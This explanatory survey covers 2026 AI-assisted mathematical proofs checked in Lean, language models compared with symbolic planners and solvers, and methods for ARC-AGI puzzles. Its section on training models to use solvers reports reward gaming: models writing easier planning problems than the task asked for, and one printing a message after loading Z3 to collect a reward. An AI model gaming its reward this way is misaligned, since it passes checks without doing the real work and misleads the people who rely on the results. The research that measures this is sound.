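Symbolic programs can also help before there is a proof to check. The Jacobian conjecture is a well-known problem in algebraic geometry about maps given by polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced on X that he had found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5, which had been public for only a few weeks, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

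A counterexample like this is hard to find but can be checked with algebra alone. A program calculates the determinant, then confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place, so the map has no inverse. Fortune (2026) reports that Lean users had checked Alpöge's counterexample within hours.

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function encode how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis says that all of them, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% do, and in August an unreleased Claude model raised this to 67.2%. According to MindStudio, a member of Anthropic's staff who was not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis and repeatedly told it to keep going. Claude ran 60 copies of itself as sub-agents, which tried about 650 approaches without success before finding one that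 worked. It ran about 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts in the process.

Scripts can't prove a statement about infinitely many zeros, but they can quickly show that a proposed inequality fails for particular values, so the model doesn't try to prove it. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the argument, and Claude and another member of staff wrote a Lean version that passed the Comparator check. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. If he is right, the user's encouragement only gave the model more time to find that idea.

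Symbolic computation played a smaller role in the zeta run than in the Robbins and Pythagorean triples proofs, where people had reduced each problem to a search in a fixed formal language. The model had to work out what to search for and used programs to test its ideas.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that a smooth flow stays smooth if no external force acts on it, in unbounded space (A) or in space that repeats periodically (B). Statements C and D say that a flow can break down under a smooth external force, in the same two settings respectively.

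In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved C and D. In their solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force creates a vortex. The vortex spirals inward and stretches "like spaghetti", as OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) puts it. Its central region shrinks and speeds up without limit, although the total energy stays finite. The proof resolves the problem as Clay posed it but doesn't disprove A or B, which concern fluids with no external force.

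OpenAI began on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of Clay's problems. It gave different versions of each open problem to separate groups of agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The researchers then steered the effort in three ways:

1. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was promising and moved agents to it from other problems.
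2. They gave these agents the Euler solution.
3. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others.

A group of about 10,000 agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalising it in Lean. The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion output tokens, out of about 300 billion for all the problems. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI used a stronger internal model whose running costs are not public, but Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI also estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

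Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the agents' strategy to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined infinitely many well-behaved flows, or "layers", into one that develops a singularity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the forces could add up to one that wasn't smooth, and Clay's problem requires a smooth one. The agents overcame this obstacle.

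Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge along the same lines for about a year, with help from several companies' models. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations with an external force. This work had started the rumours. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on his sessions in Codex, where he and Alpöge had put all their drafts. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It considers it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The two Euler proofs differ significantly, and OpenAI's needs no external force.

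Without a full record of the training data, nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly how much of the idea came from the model. But the agents clearly benefited from a strategy people had published, a rumour that suggested where to look, and researchers who passed ideas between groups.

### Local smoothing and VP ≠ VNP

OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the proof to 18 October and the Lean version to the following day. The theorem also settles the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. That conjecture concerns how little space a needle needs to point in every direction. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

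VP ≠ VNP is a problem in theoretical computer science about how hard it is to calculate certain formulas. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices too, the permanent is the determinant's formula with every minus sign changed to a plus. A computer can find the determinant of a 20 × 20 matrix almost instantly by elimination, but writing out its permanent term by term takes 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, products. Faster methods exist, but the new theorem rules out any that needs only polynomially many additions and multiplications as the matrix grows.

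Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP on 23 November, both with Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result does not settle P ≠ NP itself. It concerns a whole class of possible algorithms, so no search for a single example could have proved it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November in a four-page note, with Lean code but no paper. The proof also covers the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

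The argument descends from Stepanov's method, which proved a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. That method relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial is zero at the same point. For example, (x − 1)³ has a zero of multiplicity three at x = 1. Multiplicity is usually detected by differentiating, so it has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a richer setting where they might work again. Claude then proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over prime powers up to X, the chain would have length √X.

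Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" in a note that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The note includes a timeline that begins on 6 October with an OpenAI result on Stepanov determinants and ends on 16 November. So the proof drew on an expert's choice of direction, Anthropic's model and a result announced by OpenAI.

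*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) argues that current AI could not have solved the problem alone, because Alpöge guided it for months. Marcus is right that the AI did not solve it alone, but nobody has shown that it couldn't have. The October release shows that models can settle hundreds of open problems from single prompts, although the solutions to Navier–Stokes and Riemann, the most famous problems whose history is public, both involved a good deal of steering. A direct test would be to give the same model the problem and the literature up to early October, without Alpöge's guidance.

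The proof's correctness is in much less doubt. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in it a day after the announcement. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. They also exported the proof as plain data and checked it separately, so that malicious code in the Lean files could not interfere.

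*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the independent checker nanoda took 28 minutes to check the proof on 80 processor threads, and the verified kernel con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. An older version of con-leche, which came with Lean, could not process the proof because it didn't support one of the data types. The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. The Pythagorean triples proof, for a far more limited theorem, took up more than 3,000 times as much space because it covered a vast number of separate cases.

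Nobody can yet explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end. Maier reports that Alpöge admits not having mastered large parts of it and chose not to publish a prose version of more than 250,000 pages. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three companies' models. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen assumptions but doesn't prove any of them (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

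On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a human attempt, a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Only the 17 million lines of code have settled the question, though Masullo's draft is easier to read.

### Formalising and shortening proofs

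Some of the largest Lean projects of 2026 formalised arguments that people had found long before. Anthropic formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s with help from Richard Taylor. Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which took about a hundred mathematicians several decades. For these theorems, the models translated the existing arguments into Lean and filled in details, and Lean checked the result.

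Much of the Riemann proof is formalisation of this kind too. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only 6.6% of the code is the final argument. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, including many established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. The 17 million lines therefore reflect the gaps in Lean's library and the wordiness of the code more than the difficulty of the new idea.

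Volunteers tried to shorten the code by automatically deleting everything that the final theorem did not use. This would have removed only about 8%, and the shortened version never compiled. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic instead rewrote the proof with Claude's help. On 25 November, five days after the original announcement, they released a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000.

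The shorter version has the same theorem statements as the original, and all six kernels accepted it when Rubinstein ran it through them. Without such checks, a rewrite this drastic would normally raise fresh doubts about the proof. Besides certifying the finished result, the symbolic checker let people and a model change nearly every line without having to trust each other's work. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. The short version takes one to two hours on an ordinary computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, provided Mathlib is already compiled. By Jay's rough conversion, it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics.

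## Planning and logic puzzles given to both kinds of system

Planning tasks and logic puzzles make it easier to compare models with symbolic systems, because researchers can give both the same tasks and check every answer with a simple program. The mathematical results of 2026 are a poor basis for this comparison because the two kinds of system rarely attempted the same problem.

### From five blocks to 477

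In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published PlanBench, a set of planning tests that supplied much of the early evidence that language models could not plan. Its best-known task, Blocksworld, gives the positions of some blocks and asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges them, one block at a time. Suppose A sits on B, C stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A is already on B, but it has to go onto the table so that B can move onto C, and then A goes back onto B.

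The PlanBench tasks have at most five blocks, and their shortest plans have at most 16 steps. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as a baseline. The model solved only 24% of the tasks with a chain of thought. It solved none of the tasks in Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the same rules but disguises the names of the objects and relations. Names make no difference to a planner, so this failure suggested that the model relied on what the words usually mean.

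Corrêa and colleagues set much harder tasks. They generated 360 new ones, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt and no tools, while each planner had 30 minutes. A separate program checked the plans. The researchers also repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string:

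| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 did about as well as LAMA, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's track for plan quality. Both companies have since released stronger models. But the totals hide large differences between types of task:

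| Type of task (45 of each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|
| Serving sandwiches to children with allergies | 44 | 23 |
| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts | 45 | 30 |
| Stacking blocks | 34 | 29 |
| Painting floor tiles | 25 | 21 |
| Delivering packages | 30 | 33 |
| Pushing boxes around a grid (Sokoban) | 15 | 22 |
| Carrying passengers in a lift | 36 | 45 |
| Coordinating planetary rovers | 16 | 31 |

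The model was especially good at tasks where the plan repeats the same few actions. Lift plans are repetitive too, but they can exceed 1,400 steps, which may be why the planner still did better there. Using the better system for each type of task would have solved 279 of the 360 tasks.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks when they used random names. In its chain of thought, it often identified a familiar puzzle, such as Sokoban, from structure alone, so it may have benefited from seeing similar tasks in training. But it never identified the sandwich, spanner, lift or rover tasks, and it still solved 134 of those with random names, compared with 141 with normal names. Memory of familiar puzzles therefore can't explain most of its success.

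Planners still need far less computing power than language models. They use one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory, and typically solve a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. The comparison accepted any valid plan, but planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

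### Apple's Towers of Hanoi experiment

In June 2025, before most of these results, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. They used four puzzles, of which the Towers of Hanoi became the most famous. In it, the player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player can move only one disc at a time and cannot place a disc on top of a smaller one.

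To move n discs, you move the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1

Since M(1) = 1, this gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. Researchers can therefore make the solution much longer without changing the rules.

Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. They limited Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs and then fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached this size, the models started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt, so that they only had to carry it out, did not help.

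#### Output limits

The best-known reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can write out the solution for 12 discs (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191 moves). Shojaee and colleagues later removed puzzles with more than 12 discs.

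This limit can't explain the failures at eight discs, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models stop early because they expect the answer to be too long, and cites output from one that gives this reason. That may explain some failures, but with eight discs the first wrong move typically came around move 40, which looks more like an error than an attempt to shorten the answer.

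Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the explanation directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still struggled with about eight discs or more. Two copies of the model working together did even worse, and often moved discs back and forth without making progress.

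#### Unsolvable puzzles

Lawsen was clearly right that the original experiment counted unsolvable cases of another puzzle as failures. In this puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues now consider only smaller cases and point out that models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

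Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could reliably solve the river-crossing puzzle for 100 actor-agent pairs with a boat that holds four people. This version is easier than its size suggests because two pairs can cross and one can row back, repeatedly, without separating any actor from their agent. The model performed worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

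#### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. The models answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate the accuracy precisely. The program can be very short because it only has to state the three-part method above and apply it recursively.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding the puzzle. They wanted to know whether a model could carry out a long procedure by itself, so it makes sense that they would forbid programs, just as a teacher might forbid calculators. There is no reason to forbid programs when the goal is only to get the discs moved.

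A scaffold can also make a model reliable without having it write a program. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents MAKER, which solved the puzzle for 20 discs, or 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It gives each move to a separate agent, discards responses that show signs of trouble, and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of the others. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about

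((1 − p) / p)ᵏ

If each vote is correct 99% of the time and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the chance of an error at each step is about one in a million, so the whole solution would be right about a third of the time. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that to 99%, if the errors are independent. MAKER avoids compounding errors by not requiring any one agent to carry out a long procedure, the ability that the Apple experiment tested.

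The Apple results were good evidence about models of early 2025 but did not establish a permanent limit. Several of the newer models that Corrêa and colleagues tested wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps without tools, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps.

### A robot with a symbolic planner

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus considers the replies to Apple's paper weak and argues that a 2026 robotics study has vindicated the paper. In that study, Timothy Duggan, Pierrick Lorang, Hong Lu and Matthias Scheutz at Tufts University tested two kinds of system on a Towers of Hanoi task with blocks: vision-language-action models, which learn to turn images and instructions directly into a robot's movements, and a hybrid of neural networks and a symbolic planner.

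According to the figures Marcus quotes from the study, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, compared with 34% for the better of two learned models. With four blocks, which had not come up in training, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and both learned models failed. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

Four blocks need only 15 moves, far fewer than the puzzles that the models in Apple's study failed. A planner given an accurate description can find those moves every time, so the hybrid's failures presumably came from perceiving or handling the blocks. The study is a good argument for giving this kind of robot a planner. But Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was built for the task, and robot-control models are quite different from the large reasoning models that now compete with planners.

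### Translating a puzzle for a solver

A language model can turn ordinary text into the formal description that a planner or solver needs. In Logic-LM (2023), a model translates a logic puzzle into constraints and a solver finds the answer. LLM+P does the same for planning. In LLM-Modulo, which Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model instead suggests plans and revises them using feedback from external checkers.

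A puzzle in *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how translation works. Adam, Beth and Chris each have a different drink (tea, coffee or water) and a different job (doctor, teacher or engineer).

| In words | As a constraint |
|---|---|
| Adam drinks tea | drink(Adam) = tea |
| The doctor drinks coffee | for each person p, if job(p) = doctor then drink(p) = coffee |
| Beth is not the engineer | job(Beth) ≠ engineer |
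| Chris is not the doctor | job(Chris) ≠ doctor |
| Adam is not the teacher | job(Adam) ≠ teacher |
| Everyone has a different drink and job | all drinks differ, all jobs differ |

Usmanova and colleagues describe a puzzle in which a model must match three people to their jobs and drinks. Adam drinks tea, so he can't be the doctor. Neither can Chris, so Beth is the doctor and drinks coffee. Adam must then be the engineer, and Chris is the teacher and drinks water. The model reaches this solution in its chain of thought but lists Adam as the teacher in its final answer, a mistake that a symbolic solver would not make.

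However, a solver can't check whether the constraints match the puzzle. If the model leaves out the clue that Adam is not the teacher, there are two solutions, and the solver may return the wrong one. If the model leaves out the last row, there are 24 solutions. A correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct translation, because the model can leave out the clue about Beth, which the other clues already imply, without changing the answer.

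Usmanova and colleagues try to catch mistakes earlier. In their system, the model states one deduction at a time, and a small symbolic program rejects any that contradicts those already accepted. When the program also suggested which unknown to work on next, Claude Haiku solved all 14 puzzles, compared with none using a chain of thought and none using Logic-LM. Those zeros are hard to believe, since Haiku solved two of the puzzles when asked for the answer directly, and the researchers note that a faulty program for reading answers affected some of their other baselines. The symbolic program checks only for contradictions, so it can accept a false deduction that is consistent with the earlier ones.

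#### Plans for the wrong problem

Translation errors are especially easy to miss in planning because a mistake can make the task easier. In the earlier truck and parcel example, a model might leave out the truck's return journey. The planner would then find a valid plan with four actions instead of six and report success.

Zhang and colleagues found that on four PlanBench domains, LLM+P with GPT-4o produced a description that the planner could solve 35.5% of the time, but about a fifth of those descriptions did not match the original task. Of the mismatched descriptions, 34% had wrong rules for the actions, 31% weakened the goal, 19% confused objects or their types, and 16% left out a constraint.

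Newer models translate more accurately, at least on small tasks. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate goals written by video game testers into PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best reached 96%. A full translation must also correctly specify the objects, the starting state and the rules for every action.

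Whether translation beats direct planning depends on how well the system translates. *PDDLCoder* (2026) compares several methods on planning problems in ordinary language, using DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model solved 74.5% of the problems by planning directly with a chain of thought, while two older translation methods solved 45.3% and 34.9%. PDDLCoder, an agent that uses tools to write the description for the planner, solved 89.6%. It uses many more input tokens than the other translation methods, but a planner can reuse the description it writes.

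### Training models to use solvers

Developers can also train a model to translate better by using a planner or solver to supply the reward, but the model may learn to write easier problems instead. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a model only for descriptions that the planner could solve, 36% of its successes were for the wrong task, compared with 20% for LLM+P.

The paper's own method uses one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three roles. An Actor writes the description, a Judge predicts whether the planner will be able to solve it, and an Editor makes up to five repairs based on the planner's error messages. Of the trained model's descriptions, 70.8% were solvable, and 66.3% were both solvable and faithful to the task. Repairs accounted for about 25 percentage points of the 70.8%. The Judge's contribution is less clear, because the paper gives two success rates for the version without it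 on Mystery Blocksworld, 0% in one comparison and 13% in another.

In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) guard against the same problem by comparing formulas. They trained models on puzzles generated from SAT formulas, so they knew the correct translation of each one. A solver looks for values that satisfy either the model's formula or the correct one, but not both. If there are none, the formulas are equivalent and the model gets an extra reward. The model also gets a point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know", and loses slightly more than a point for a wrong answer, so a random guess on a yes-or-no question scores worse on average than "I don't know".

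Without the reward for equivalence, the model sometimes wrote a program that only loaded the solver Z3 and printed a message, which earned a small reward for using the solver. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 91.2%, and the share of correct translations fell from 94.0% to 80.6%.

The full method worked very well on the kind of puzzle it used for training, but less well on others:

| Model | SAT-Bench (same kind of puzzle) | Enigmata (other puzzles) |
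|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 14.1% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained to use code, with no reward for using solvers | 83.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with SAT-RL | 97.2% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.0% | 70.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.0% | 72.5% |

The first score exaggerates the improvement, because fewer than 20% of the untrained model's answers were in a format the grading program could read. The comparison with ordinary code training is fairer, and suggests that learning to use solvers added about 12 to 14 points. A small model can therefore beat a much more general one on puzzles that suit a solver and resemble its training problems, but general ability still mattered more on other puzzles.

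### Whether stronger models need less symbolic help

Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, measured how the value of symbolic help changes with the model. Their task was to prove that short C programs behave correctly. The hard part is finding a loop invariant, a statement that is true before a loop starts and stays true after every pass. One of their examples starts with x = 1 and an unknown y, and repeats these steps while x is at most 10:

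1. Set y to 10 − x.
2. Add 1 to x.

The aim is to prove that y is less than 10 at the end. A useful invariant is "x = 1 or x + y = 11". The loop ends only when x is at least 11, so y is then at most 0.

Before calling the model, the system tries every simple comparison between two variables or between a variable and a constant. A symbolic verifier keeps the ones that are invariants. In the example it finds x ≥ 1, which is true but not enough. The model then suggests more complicated statements, and the system splits them into parts and keeps those that the verifier can prove. Pirzada and colleagues compared this system with a version that had no symbolic candidates and accepted or rejected each of the model's suggestions as a whole:

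| Model | Solved without symbolic help | Solved with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 307 | 342 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 328 | 352 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 380 | 382 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 409 | 424 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 428 | 431 | 3 |

There were 499 solvable problems. Another count, which excludes problems solvable only if integers have no size limit, gives a gain of 36 problems for Llama-3.1-8B and zero for GPT-OSS-120B. With the simple comparisons alone, the verifier solved 75 problems that it could not solve unaided. GPT-OSS-120B could find the same invariants itself, so the comparisons saved it work but did not enable it to solve more problems.

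The trend is not uniform, since GPT-OSS-20B gained more than Qwen2.5-32B despite starting from a higher score. Small differences may be due to chance. The scores with symbolic help are the best of three runs, while the others come from a single run. GPT-OSS-120B solved 428 problems in two of its three runs with help. The study tested only open models, mostly on short programs with a single loop, and some of the problems may have been in the models' training data.

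The experiment removed only the symbolic suggestions and the step that split up the model's own suggestions. The verifier still checked every invariant in both versions, and a proof from even the strongest model would be much less useful without that check. The symbolic suggestions were also very simple, such as comparing x with 1. A strong model can easily think of these, but it may not be able to replace a solver's search through millions of combinations. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about half as many rover tasks as Scorpion Maidu, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did better with a planner than without one. Stronger models are likely to make simple hints redundant well before they make large searches or independent checks redundant.

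## Inferring new rules from a few examples

Planners and solvers work out what follows from given rules, whereas ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles, requires discovering the rule from a few examples. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, published the first version in 2019 alongside *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a paper that defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.

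Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell has one of ten colours, and the solver gets two attempts. Every puzzle has its own rule, but all the rules rely on ideas that children usually acquire before age four, such as objects and counting. Two people who tried the private puzzles in the first version scored 97% and 98%.

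### Solving one puzzle in two ways

Suppose a puzzle uses grids of three rows and three columns:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Red cell in the top left corner | Blue cell in the top right corner |
| Example 2 | Red cell in the bottom left corner | Blue cell in the bottom right corner |
| Test | Red cells in the top left corner and the middle of the left edge | ? |

A symbolic program might have four operations: mirror the grid left to right, flip it top to bottom, turn it a quarter clockwise, and change red to blue. These operations can form 20 sequences of one or two steps. Four of the sequences fit the first example, and they combine the colour change with either the mirror or the quarter turn, in either order. The second example rules out the quarter turn, which would put the blue cell in the top left corner. Applying the mirror and the colour change to the test grid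 gives blue cells in the top right corner and the middle of the right edge.

A language model might start by writing a Python program that rotates the grid and changes the colour. The scaffolding runs the program on both examples, and the second output is wrong. The model then replaces the rotation with a reflection, and the new program passes. The model needs only two attempts, and it could have written an operation that wasn't supplied in advance.

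Fitting the examples doesn't prove that a rule is right. "Move every red cell two columns to the right and make it blue" also fits both examples. It gives the same answer on this test grid, but would give a different one if the grid had a red cell on the right. Solvers therefore need a way to choose between rules that fit, and most prefer simpler ones.

### Program search and learned libraries

Trying every program quickly becomes infeasible. With 100 operations instead of four, there are 10 billion five-step programs. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search over operations that people had written. Such search remained the dominant approach for three years.

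A better search can do much more with the same kind of operations. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, which has no neural network and searches for simple programs that make few errors on the examples. For the puzzle above, a program that listed both outputs cell by cell would make no errors, but "mirror and recolour" is much shorter. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

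DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, learns new operations as it goes. It repeats three stages:

1. It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, starting with those that a neural network rates as most likely.
2. It finds pieces that many of the solutions share and adds them to its library as new operations.
3. It trains the network on the tasks it has solved and on invented tasks, which it makes by running random programs from the library.

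A larger library makes solutions shorter. With 100 operations, a four-step program is one of 100 million. If DreamCoder has already added each half of the program as a single operation, it only has to search 102², or about 10,400, two-step programs. But each added operation gives every later search more options to consider, so an operation is worth adding only if it is useful often enough. Eric Pang's 2025 system combines this idea with a language model, which writes Python programs and builds up a library of useful functions.

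### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training adjusts a network's weights on a puzzle's examples just before it answers. With only three examples, systems usually create more by rotating all the grids in a puzzle or swapping their colours. The network still has to find the rule, but it does so by gradually changing its weights, and nobody can read the rule from them afterwards. This method reached 53.5% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists a higher score, 55.5%, for the team MindsAI. NVARC, a team from Nvidia, won the 2025 competition by using test-time training on a model with four billion weights.

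Some much smaller networks have done surprisingly well with no pretraining on text. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has seven million weights. It keeps a current answer and a separate set of working notes, both stored as numbers. It updates the notes several times, uses them to improve the answer, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. The repetition adds sequential computation, much as writing out steps does for a language model.

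CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 weights. It starts from random weights and trains on a single puzzle to find the shortest description of the grids. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each with a consumer graphics card. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on the examples from all the puzzles together. The 67 cents covered the public set of 400 puzzles, less than a fifth of a cent each.

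### Reasoning models and refinement loops

A large reasoning model looks for the rule in its chain of thought by proposing possible rules and checking them against the grids. The length of this reasoning varies widely. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens, while the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

In a refinement loop, a scaffold tests each proposed rule on the examples and prompts the model to revise it. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt used GPT-4o to write programs this way and reached 50% on ARC-AGI-1. Jeremy Berman later had a model write the rules in English instead of Python, which made some of them easier to express. According to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), Berman's system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

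The methods compare as follows:

| System | What it searches | What it learns | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 winner | Programs made of hand-written operations | Nothing | 20% | – | – |
| AlexNot | The same, guided by hand-written hints | Nothing | – | 13% | $0.000035 |
| Pang's system | Python programs from a language model | A library of functions | 77% | 26% | $2.56 (ARC-AGI-1) |
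| NVARC | Settings of a network's weights | Weights, adjusted to each puzzle | – | 24% | $0.20 |
| TRM | Successive versions of an answer | Weights, without pretraining on text | 45% | 8% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Chains of thought | Weights, from general training | – | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a loop by the company Poetiq | Repeatedly revised solutions | Nothing beyond the model's training | – | 54% | $31 |

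Small differences in score in this table mean little, because some scores are for public puzzles and others for private ones. Costs differ far more. Poetiq's loop added 23 points to Gemini's score and multiplied the cost by 38.

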